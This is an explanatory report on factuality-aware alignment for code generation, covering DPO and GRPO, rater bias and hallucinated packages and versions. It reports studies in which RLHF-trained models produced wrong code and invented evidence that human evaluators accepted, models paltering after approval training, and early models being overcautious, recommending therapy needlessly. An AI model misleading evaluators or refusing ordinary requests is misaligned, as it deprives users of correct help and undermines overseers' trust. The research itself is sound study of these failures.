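# Factuality-aware alignment for code generation and programming question answering

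## What is factuality-aware alignment?

Factuality-aware alignment is a way of training a language model so that the factual claims in its answers are true more often. It is part of post-training, which developers do after a model has learned to produce fluent text. Ordinary post-training rewards answers that people like, that follow instructions or that avoid harm. Factuality-aware alignment adds a separate signal for truth. A person or, more often, a program compares the claims in an answer with an authoritative source, such as official documentation or a registry of software packages. Training then makes answers whose claims match the source more probable. Factuality here means agreement with the world, and the source is used to check it. A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or has no basis. In programming, it often involves a function, parameter or package that does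 not exist.

### The training it builds on

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. Pre-training fits those probabilities to an enormous collection of text. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any document, including a false one, but it is not yet a good assistant. Alignment, in the narrow technical sense, is the further training that makes it one. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the phrase "factuality-aware alignment", describes the usual procedure as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning. During SFT, the model learns to imitate example responses, often written by people. During reinforcement learning, it generates its own responses, each receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

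Nobody can score millions of responses by hand, so developers usually train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two responses a judge would prefer. If the judges are people, the procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF); if another model does the judging, it is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The reward model gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a number *r*(*x*, *y*), and the gap between two such numbers determines the predicted probability that the judge prefers one response to the other. Training then looks for the model that maximises

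$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, d(x,y) \,\big], \qquad d(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here π_θ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model being trained, with weights θ, gives response *y* to prompt *x*. The same probability under a frozen reference model is π_ref(*y*|*x*). The reference is usually the model after SFT (*β-DPO*, 2024). The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over prompts and responses. The difference *d*(*x*, *y*) measures how far the model has drifted from the reference, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Without the penalty, training tends to produce odd, awkward text that still scores well.

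Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), noticed that the maximisation above has an exact solution, and that the solution ties rewards to probabilities. The reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of how much more probable the optimal model makes it than the reference does, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt and the extra term cancels. Only the two models' probabilities remain, so developers can train directly on pairs of responses by minimising this loss:

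$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, d(x,y_w) - \beta\, d(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The preferred response is *y_w* (for "win"), the rejected one is *y_l* (for "lose"), and the average now runs over prompts with their response pairs. The drift *d* is the same as before. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the model and the reference assign the same probabilities, so both values of *d* are zero and the loss is −log ½, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63 with β at 0.1.

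The loss is the same whether *y_w* is the truer response, the politer one or the longer one, so only the developers' choice of pairs makes DPO factuality-aware. That choice is easy to get wrong because annotators often prefer a fluent or confident response even when it is incorrect. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) addresses this problem by adding factuality labels to the preference data.

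The other relevant algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for a mathematics model. The model samples several responses to one prompt, and each response gets a reward. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards for the group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Older reinforcement learning methods needed a second large network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's scores for that estimate instead, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains.

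Suppose a model samples eight answers to a factual question and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the model learns nothing from the group if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, because every reward then equals the average. So if a model never produces the right function name in its samples, GRPO cannot reinforce it, and the model has to learn the name another way, such as through an earlier round of SFT.

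### One question and three answers

The example from here on is this question: "Which Python standard-library call parses an ISO 8601 date-time string, and since which version?" ISO 8601 is the international standard for writing dates and times, as in 2024-01-01T02:32:21Z, where the final Z marks universal time. According to the Python documentation, the call is `datetime.fromisoformat()`, available since version 3.7. Before version 3.11, it parsed only the formats that Python's `isoformat()` methods can write. Since then it has parsed most valid ISO 8601 strings, with a few exceptions, such as dates without a day and dates written as a year and a day number.

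The question therefore has two defensible version numbers, 3.7 and 3.11, although it seems to call for only one. The name could also be `datetime.strptime()`, which can read such a string if the programmer specifies the format. Facts about software tend to depend on conditions like these.

A good answer is short:

> `datetime.fromisoformat()`, since Python 3.7. It has accepted most ISO 8601 formats only since 3.11.

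A worse answer can easily look better:

> The recommended way to read timestamps is `datetime.parse_iso8601()`, which joined the standard library in Python 3.4. It handles time-zone offsets and the trailing Z, returns a timezone-aware object, and needs no third-party package.

The documentation lists every constructor of the `datetime` class, and `parse_iso8601` is not among them. The name is an invention for this example, and the details that make the answer sound expert describe nothing at all. A third possible answer makes no attempt on the name:

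> I think the datetime module has a method for this, but I'm not sure what it's called or which version introduced it. The module's documentation will list it.

| | Short correct answer | Confident invention | Admission of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | True | False | Nothing false, but the question stays open |
| Honesty | Yes, if the model gives this answer reliably | No, if the name changes from one attempt to the next | Yes, if the model really lacks the fact |
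| Expressed confidence | High, and right | High, and wrong | Low, with no answer to be wrong about |
| Code that follows the answer | Runs on 3.7 or later, within the stated limits | Stops with an error at the call | None to run |

The row on honesty is conditional because honesty is agreement between what a model states and what it has grounds to believe, and a single answer does not reveal those grounds. If a popular but mistaken tutorial for `parse_iso8601` had appeared throughout the training text, a model that repeated it would be honest but wrong. *FAITH* (Dong et al., 2026) tests for these grounds by sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how far they agree, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty et al., 2026). It then sorts the result by whether the model appears to have the knowledge and whether its answer reflects it. Agreement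 among samples is only a proxy for knowledge, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

Calibration measures how closely the confidence a model expresses matches how often it is right, so it has to be assessed over many answers. If a model sounds completely certain in a hundred answers and sixty of them are correct, it is badly calibrated. If it expressed about 60 per cent confidence in each of those answers instead, it would be well calibrated, but the same forty would still be wrong. Better calibration would help a developer decide what to look up.

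Faithfulness is agreement with a text that the user or the system has supplied, whether or not the text is true. For years, Python's documentation warned that `fromisoformat()` did not parse arbitrary ISO 8601 strings. The warning appears in a 2019 change, *Add alternative to fromisoformat in documentation*, which pointed readers to a third-party parser. An answer about current Python that is faithful to that old page is now out of date. Retrieval, which fetches documents when a question is asked and gives them to the model with the question, can therefore pass on errors in those documents.

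Researchers do not always distinguish these properties. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey of what people mean by "alignment", groups 17 papers into one cluster that covers factual grounding, consistency across a conversation, and agreement between a model's internal state and its responses. This grouping makes sense as a description of what users want, but it is too coarse for training because rewarding one of these properties can leave the others unchanged.

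### When the program works and the explanation is false

In code the nearest neighbour of factuality is functional correctness: whether a program does what the user asked, which developers usually judge by running tests. The two overlap. An invented function is a false claim about the library, and a program that calls it also fails. But they come apart as soon as a model explains its code. Suppose a model writes this function for a project that runs on Python 3.10:

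```python
from datetime import datetime

def parse_timestamp(text):
    # fromisoformat accepts any ISO 8601 string since Python 3.7
    return datetime.fromisoformat(text)
```

A test that inputs the string 2024-01-01T02:32:21 and compares the result with the expected date succeeds even though the comment is false. Anyone who relies on the comment will sooner or later input a string that ends in Z. A user on Python's discussion forum did this and found that `fromisoformat()` rejected 2024-01-01T02:32:21Z as invalid but accepted the same string without the Z. The user asked, *Why does python not support the `Z` suffix for UTC timezone?* Someone replied that the call worked on their builds and guessed that support was recent. The comment is still wrong on a current version, because "any" ignores the exceptions in the documentation.

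A reward that depends only on test results would give this response full marks, including the comment. A model can also describe `fromisoformat()` perfectly and then call it on the wrong variable. Tests and fact checks catch different errors, so a stronger result on one cannot replace a result on the other.

### From general text to code

Models were trained for factuality before the term "factuality-aware alignment" appeared. Tian and colleagues had already used DPO on pairs of a model's own responses, with an automatic fact-checker choosing the better response in each pair. Lin and colleagues objected that this work considered only factuality and ignored how the training affected a model's ability to follow instructions. Their paper, FLAME (short for "FactuaLity-aware AlignMEnt"), appeared in May 2024 and at the NeurIPS conference that December. It covers general text, with biographies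 as the main test, and uses separate rewards for factuality and for following instructions. Huang and Chen, in *FactAlign* (2024), credit FLAME with introducing factuality-aware alignment.

*CodeSimpleQA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) brought the phrase "factuality-aware alignment" to code models in December 2025. It argued that most benchmarks for these models test whether programs run, but not whether the models get programming knowledge right. The paper defines factuality as the ability to produce information that can be verified against authoritative sources, and describes training a model on programming questions with SFT and then GRPO.

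The term "factuality-aware alignment" now covers both teaching a model to stay within what it has learned and teaching it more facts. Lin and colleagues found that training a model on unfamiliar facts encourages hallucination, so for factual questions they fine-tuned the model on text it had generated itself. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on tens of millions of question-and-answer pairs, which another model had written from web documents, to teach it more facts. If Lin and colleagues are right about unfamiliar facts, the two aims may conflict.

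"Factuality alignment", the broader term, is best read as the name for a family of methods that differ in where their factuality signal comes from. FLAME and FactAlign split long answers into separate claims and check each against retrieved evidence, while CodeSimpleQA compares a short answer with a reference answer. Self-Alignment for Factuality, a method in *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025), has the model evaluate its own claims. This signal is arguably closer to honesty than to factuality, because it uses no outside source. These methods don't always work. When Amatya and colleagues trained the same base model with five of them, they found hardly any significant improvement over the untrained version.

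The methods also differ in how they treat abstention, meaning a refusal to answer or an admission of not knowing. The CodeSimpleQA reward, used by Yang and colleagues, is 1 for a match with the reference answer and 0 for anything else. The wrong answer `parse_iso8601` and an admission of uncertainty both earn 0, so a model loses nothing by guessing. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, has a correctness term of +2 for a right answer, +1 for an explicit abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so a wrong guess at the function's name scores two points less than admitting ignorance.

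## How does it differ from training for helpfulness or harmlessness?

Factuality-aware alignment can use the same algorithms as training for helpfulness or harmlessness, so it differs mainly in what the judge can look up before giving a reward. Someone comparing two chatbot answers usually sees only the conversation and the answers.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
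| What earns a reward | The response that the judge finds more useful | The response that the judge finds less harmful | Claims that agree with a source |
| Who or what judges | People, then a reward model that predicts their choices | People who try to provoke bad behaviour, or a model with written criteria | A program or model that compares claims with the source |
| Evidence before the judge | The conversation and the responses | The conversation and the responses | The response, plus documents or a reference answer |
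| Error the judge misses | A plausible false claim | A false claim that offends and endangers nobody | A mistake in the source, or a true answer to the wrong question |

Under these objectives, the three answers to the date-parsing question come out in different orders:

| Objective | Short correct answer | Confident invention | Admission of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, if the rater checks nothing | Second | First | Third |
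| Helpfulness, if the rater runs the call | First | Third | Second |
| Harmlessness | Tied | Tied | Tied |
| Factuality | First | Last, or tied for last | Second, or tied for last |

The top row is a prediction based on what researchers know about raters, because nobody has tested this example on a panel. The answer using the invented `parse_iso8601` is longer, mentions time zones and sounds expert. The same answer drops to the bottom in the second row because the call fails immediately and wastes the rater's time. The ties in the last row depend on whether the reward is the same for a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance.

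### What happened to "honest"

Developers often describe a good assistant as "helpful, honest and harmless". *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines an aligned AI in these terms. A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, as concisely as it can. A harmless one avoids offence, politely refuses to aid dangerous acts and takes care with sensitive advice.

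Askell and colleagues defined honesty more broadly than this report does, including factuality and calibration as well as candour about what the assistant knows and can do. They considered honesty more objective than helpfulness and harmlessness, so they expected that developers could train more of it without human judges, for example by using search. Factuality-aware alignment applies this idea to factuality.

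Four months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) turned the scheme into training data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collecting about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, but none specifically for honesty. They thought that methods other than pure human feedback might train honesty better. For the helpfulness comparisons, crowdworkers chose the "more helpful and honest" of two responses and were told that lying isn't helpful. False claims therefore counted against a response only if a worker noticed them. The researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and they found that workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

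### What a preference label records

A preference label records which response a person liked better, so it reflects accuracy only to the extent that the person knew the subject or looked it up. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers on only about 63 per cent of comparisons, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

They also tested what their reward model had learned from such labels, using pairs of responses with a known better answer. It chose correctly in 86 per cent of cases, compared with a reported human average of 75 per cent. It made three notable mistakes with high confidence, each time preferring a polished, misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the question was how US presidential elections work. In one response, the writer said they didn't know and suggested Google. The other response described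 the Electoral College in detail but put the number of electors at 270 instead of 538. The reward model strongly preferred the second. People had written both responses, whereas the reward model had been trained only on text from models, so this shows a weakness but not how often it matters.

Reinforcement learning can turn a slight bias of this kind into a firm habit. Written out, a reward model's predicted probability that a judge prefers response *A* to response *B* is:

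$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer the invented `parse_iso8601` answer to the short correct one. A reward model that predicts this exactly gives the invented answer a reward higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At the exact optimum from which DPO is derived, the odds of the invented answer against the correct one grow by a factor of *e* to the power 0.41/β, where β is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 58, so a model that was equally likely to give either answer would now give the invented one about 98 times out of 100. Real training usually stops short of the optimum but moves in this direction. Bai and colleagues set their penalty at only 0.001, which restrains the model far less than 0.1 would.

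Raters' biases are well documented. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which people approved flawed responses that were assertive, flattering or long. The evidence on length comes from a comparison of ChatGPT's answers with those on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The paper also cites a model that was rewarded based on users' upvotes on the Stack Exchange network and learned to write longer answers of lower quality. Lin and colleagues find that ordinary alignment often produces more false claims, which they also attribute to a standard reward that favors long, detailed answers. Longer answers contain more claims that could be false.

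Confidence is harder to separate from quality, since an expert who knows the answer will also sound sure. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong response to an accurate one full of hedges, so training produces models that make assertions by default. This mechanism is plausible and fits the election example, but the paper supports it with argument and earlier work, not new experiments.

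### Did preference training make models less truthful?

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) ran the most direct early test. They trained four small open models, three from the Pythia family and Llama-7B, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. The training data was about 100,000 response pairs from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each model first went through SFT on the preferred responses. One copy then went through DPO and another through proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers measured the models before and after SFT, and again after DPO or PPO.

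| Property | How they tested it | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark | Accuracy down 25% |
| Machine ethics | Recognising 983 described acts as wrong | Improved by 31% |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreement with 1,152 prejudiced statements | Up 150% |
| Privacy | Revealing details that a user had asked the model to protect | Leakage up 12% |
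| Toxicity | Continuing sentences likely to draw out abuse | No clear change |

These percentages appear to be relative. On the ethics test, for example, the share of wrongful acts that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8 per cent to 38.3 with PPO and 40.3 with DPO, which Li and colleagues report as a 31 per cent improvement. If the accuracy figure is also relative, a 25 per cent loss would take a model from 40 right answers in 100 to 30.

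Machine ethics, the property most closely related to the labels, improved, while truthfulness did not. But most of the loss of accuracy occurred during SFT, before the models had received any reward, so it is better evidence about the effect of imitating the preferred responses than about the effect of optimising for preference.

Bai and colleagues had found the opposite on TruthfulQA. Their training raised accuracy for large models, and the gain grew with model size up to 52 billion parameters. They warned that conclusions from small models might not carry over to larger ones, whereas Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models. The disagreement may come from model size or from the training method, since Bai and colleagues used reinforcement learning without a stage of imitating preferred responses. Neither study separates the two explanations. Together they show that preference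 training does not always make models less truthful, but neither tested programming facts.

### When students judged the code

Wen and colleagues tested programming, putting people in the position of a developer deciding whether to accept a program. They worried that reinforcement learning might make a model better at seeming right without making it right more often.

The researchers fine-tuned the code model DeepSeek-Coder-7B on solutions to APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. Each problem comes with 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. To design the reward, the researchers first observed their human evaluators, who wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. They then gave the model a reward of 1 whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward matched people's verdicts quite well. Its correlation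 with them was 0.59, compared with 0.49 for full correctness and 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, then judged programs the model had written before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know which version had written each program.

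| Programming task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, out of all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct hardly changed. The students put at least as much effort into programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten students made more errors than before, though with so few people the result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

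The programs explain much of this. After training, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the students had to rely on tests instead of reading the logic. They also had fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, and its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

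In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for passing all the tests. Correctness rose, wrong programs misled people much less, and the evaluators' confidence became better calibrated. The damage therefore seems to come from a reward that a wrong program can satisfy. The programming reward did not use human preferences. The earlier experiment shows what happens when a model trains against a check as limited as the one people make, and limited automatic tests would carry the same risk. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe rewards from verifiers as objective signals for cases where a program can check correctness, but the quality of those signals depends on the verifier's coverage.

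The second task was closer to ordinary preference training. Llama-2-7B answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. One of the reward models was trained on users' votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses. Approval by evaluators, who had three minutes per question, rose by 9.4 points. Correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reuses these results. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training people believed what it invented, including statistics and quotations.

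*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of the ICLR machine-learning conference, challenges these figures. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argue that major bugs may account for a significant part of the findings. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Given this critique, the study is better read as a demonstration of how people can miss errors in code than as a measurement of how much ordinary training misleads them.

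*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF in a separate experiment, and its results are consistent with the original paper's. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48 per cent. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). These results support the general worry about training for approval, but they don't show how large the effect is for code.

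### Harmless and wrong

Harmlessness training can miss false answers for a different reason. Even competent judges may pass them because they are checking for harm, not accuracy. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes the usual practice of collecting one set of labels for helpfulness and another from workers who write prompts designed to provoke harmful responses.

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a model to judge harmlessness. The judge's prompt lists three tests: whether a response is offensive or discriminatory, whether it aids a dangerous or illegal act, and whether it gives sensitive or consequential advice without care. The `parse_iso8601` answer does none of these. A false claim about a drug dose might fail the third test, but a false claim about an API (the functions a library offers programmers) would normally pass all three. An invented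 package name is a borderline case, since an attacker could register the name and publish malicious code under it. But to flag the name, the judge would have to know that the package did not exist, and the prompt doesn't include that information.

If all three answers to the date question earn the same harmlessness score, training on that score won't teach the model to prefer the true one. It can even favour a useless answer. Bai and colleagues observed that "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on prompts meant to provoke harm. As a reply to the date question, it would be harmless and contain no false claims, but it wouldn't help the user. Some of their early models became so cautious that they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

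### Isn't a false answer simply unhelpful?

One could argue that factuality needs no separate objective. A developer who asks for a function name wants one that exists, so a false answer is unhelpful to anyone who finds out, and good helpfulness training should remove it. Askell and colleagues accept a version of this argument, saying that honesty reduces to helpfulness and harmlessness because an assistant aligned with people would be honest if people value honesty. They kept honesty as a separate criterion for practical reasons, because they considered it important and distinct enough to deserve attention.

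The reply holds if the judge finds the error before giving the label. A rater who runs `parse_iso8601` sees the error within seconds and marks the answer down, so the helpfulness and factuality rewards agree. The all-tests experiment by Wen and colleagues is an example, if its result stands, because a thorough check improved the programs and left people better able to judge them. Bai and colleagues also found that general training for helpfulness and harmlessness improved the programming scores of models already fine-tuned on code, presumably because they followed instructions better. So the objectives often favor the same behavior.

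Relying on raters' judgment fails when an error is discovered after the rating, or never. A rater who saw the function with the false comment about `fromisoformat()` pass its obvious test would approve the code. By the time a string ending in Z stops the program, the label is part of the training data and nobody will revise it. Checking claims like this one against the documentation during training catches errors that raters cannot catch from experience.

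An answer can also be factual without being helpful. For example, "The `datetime` module belongs to Python's standard library" is true even when it does not answer the user's question. A model trained on factuality alone could give many such answers, so the factuality signal has to be combined with a reward for usefulness.

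## What counts as a fact in programming, and how often do models get it wrong?

A factuality reward needs a source that can settle the claim. Programming has four main kinds of source, and they answer different questions.

| Checker | What it can settle | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package registry | Whether a package or version exists | OpenCV's Python package has releases 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76, but no 4.8.0 | Whether the package is safe or suits the task |
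| Library source or type information | Whether a function exists and which parameters it takes | Python's `datetime` class has no `parse_iso8601` | Whether the function does what the user needs |
| Documentation | What a function should do, and since which version | `fromisoformat()` has read most ISO 8601 strings since Python 3.11 | Whether the page is up to date |
| Running the code | What happens with a given input and environment | On Python 3.10, `fromisoformat()` rejects a string that ends in Z | Other inputs, versions and machines |

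A registry is a public catalogue from which developers install packages, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust. Looking up a name shows whether a package exists under it, but the checker has to look up the right name. For example, Python code imports `PIL`, but PyPI lists the package as `pillow`, so a checker that looks up the import name would wrongly label the import a hallucination.

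A claim about a function or parameter is correct if it matches the library. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a checker for Android code that turns the official specification into a table of every public method and its parameter types. If a generated call isn't in the table, no such method exists. Python code often declares fewer types, so a checker may have to run it to find the same mistake, and the result holds only for the environment where it ran. For example, some older packages no longer install on Python 3.12 because it removed `distutils`, a module they need.

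None of these sources settles a claim about "best practice". The invented answer about dates, for example, began with "The recommended way to read timestamps". A checker could find out whether Python's documentation recommends a particular call, but not whether the recommendation is wise for a given project. Claims that code is "readable" or "production-ready" can't be settled this way either. A claim that code is "faster" can be checked once someone names the machine and the data. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) treats idiom and convention as a level of code separate from its grammar and meaning.

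Gao and colleagues also point out that models are more likely to hallucinate with private code, where the mistakes cannot be detected using public data. A checker that relies only on PyPI would also flag a company's internal package as invented, even though it exists.

### Packages that do not exist

Researchers have measured invented packages more than any other factual error in code. The usual baseline comes from *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024; USENIX Security Symposium 2025). They used 16 models to generate 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. The prompts were based on popular Stack Overflow questions and on tasks that another model had written from the descriptions of widely downloaded packages.

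At least 5.2 per cent of the packages in commercial models' answers did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open models. Across all 16 models the share was 19.7 per cent, or 440,445 references, according to a summary on the technology news site Slashdot. These references included 205,474 different names, and 43 per cent of the invented packages recurred across queries.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, the only one with open weights. The paper first appeared in May. For a November revision, Churilov checked every name against the live registries and replaced all the earlier figures. In the revised results, between 3.6 per cent (Haiku) and 5.0 per cent (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions named invented packages.

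The most striking change is in open models, which averaged 21.7 per cent in 2024, compared with 4.8 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2. But DeepSeek V3.2 is very large, and the 2024 group included much smaller models. Churilov warns that smaller models still in use may have rates like those of 2024. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) supports this, reporting an average of 24.7 per cent for Python across eight models, including some with fewer than two billion parameters.

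Commercial models have not clearly improved. The best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59 per cent, almost the same as Haiku's 3.63. Part of the drop between Churilov's versions comes from stricter counting. The original method gives 4.6 to 6.1 per cent on the same answers, and the largest correction was to stop counting import names like `PIL` as inventions. Churilov could apply these corrections only to the newer models' answers, so the comparison with 2024 probably favours the newer models. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, and the newer models may have trained on them.

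Counting rules can matter more than the choice of model. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, the rate rises from 24.7 to 32.3 per cent if the checker does not account for modules that come with Python and need no package. A difference of a few points between two studies therefore means little unless they count in the same way.

In 2024 the models also invented more JavaScript packages than Python ones, but all five newer models invent more Python packages. Churilov suggests that Python's mixed conventions for naming packages give a model more ways to form a plausible wrong name, though nobody has tested this.

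All five models also invented 104 of the same package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. (The May version listed 127, but 26 of those came from correct import statements.) More than half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by a single character. Shared training text could explain the overlap, for instance if tutorials refer to a package by an informal name.

### What happens when someone registers the name

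When a model invents a package name, the installation normally fails and the developer looks for something else. But if someone has published malicious code under that name, the installation succeeds and brings in the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. It is a type of supply-chain attack, which reaches a program through the outside components it depends on. A name that several models invent is a greater risk, since one malicious package could reach the users of all of them.

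Looking up a package in a registry also stops working as a fact check once somebody registers a name that a model made up, because the false claim that the package exists has become true. Spracklen and colleagues point out that a package's presence in a registry doesn't show that it is safe. A training reward based on registry lookups would have the same weakness. Other work, such as *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026), tries to remove the invented names from the model itself.

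Registration seems uncommon so far. Churilov found that within roughly six months, someone had registered real packages under 25 of 2,282 invented names, about 1 per cent. At least one package carried malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and defenders sometimes reserve such names to keep attackers out. More worryingly, the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

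The list of names that all five models invented was accidentally public for six months, but names on it were no more likely than the rest to have a package published under them. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study was so small that it could only have detected a rise from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent or more.

### Versions, crates and functions

Models can name a real package but give a version number that doesn't exist. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow, covering 267 libraries. The models had to write each library's version in a comment beside the import. The share of these versions that were real releases ranged from 79 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 91 per cent for GPT-5.4.

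Of the 2,998 version numbers that matched no release, 92 per cent followed the library's numbering style but had never existed. In a typical case, several models gave an OpenCV version as 4.8.0, leaving off the fourth part that its real version numbers have. Most of the other 8 per cent came from confusing a package's import name with its name on PyPI.

Models can also be right by luck. Six of them gave version 2.2.5 of the numerical library numpy, which came out in April 2025, after the reported end of their training data. They had apparently guessed the next number in the series. If so, the claim was factual but the models had little basis for it, so it would pass a registry check without being honest. (For some of these models, the researchers had only the model's own word for when its training data ended.)

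A real version number isn't necessarily a good choice. The typical version a model chose was released 9 to 31 months before its training data ended, probably because older releases appear in more documents. In 37 to 56 per cent of tasks, at least one chosen version had a publicly known vulnerability. That range would probably be lower for a random sample of libraries, since Wang and colleagues included only those with a recorded vulnerability. Only 20 to 63 per cent of the programs installed with the chosen versions and also passed an automatic check for misused functions and types.

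Models sometimes appear to invent a package when they have mislabelled real code. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) collected 48,494 references to crates, as Rust packages are called, from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus. It found that 22.2 per cent of the references named crates that don't exist. About 45 per cent of these were real modules, mostly from Rust's standard library, that the models had treated as separate crates.

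The true rate of invention is therefore well below 22 per cent. It may be lower still, because five of the ten most frequent "invented crates" look like standard-library names with a stray letter *t* in front, which suggests a fault in the program that extracted the names. Zheng and colleagues also say that their rate is probably slightly too high, because their list of alternative crate names was incomplete.

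Model size made no consistent difference in this test. Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, rates stayed between 18.8 and 21.6 per cent from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. The security risk is less direct in Rust than in Python or JavaScript, because mentioning a crate in source code installs nothing until the developer adds it to the project's dependencies.

Models can also invent functions and parameters within a package. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, define a library hallucination as code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed. They ran six models on three sets of Python tasks that require libraries. Between 8.1 and 40 per cent of responses used a feature that does not exist.

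These models were old or small (they included GPT-4, Claude 3 and Qwen3 8B), so the range is weak evidence about current systems. The researchers also counted errors by the kind that occurred when the program ran, and some of these, such as type errors, can also come from ordinary bugs. The results still suggest that checking package names alone would miss many false claims about libraries.

### When the request contains the mistake

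In most of these studies, the model chooses the package, but users sometimes name one that doesn't exist. If a user asks how to load environment variables (a program's settings) from a file in JavaScript, the model can fall back on a package that appears often in its training data. But the user might ask to do this with the npm package `dotenv-vault-lite`, which doesn't exist. A good answer then has to correct the user's assumption that it does.

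A model working from memory has difficulty rejecting a nonexistent package name because it has no list of real packages to check. An unfamiliar name might be invented, or it might belong to a real package that was rare in the training text or released later. The name also makes installation and usage instructions a likely continuation, whether or not the package exists, because tutorials and documentation usually name a package before giving those instructions.

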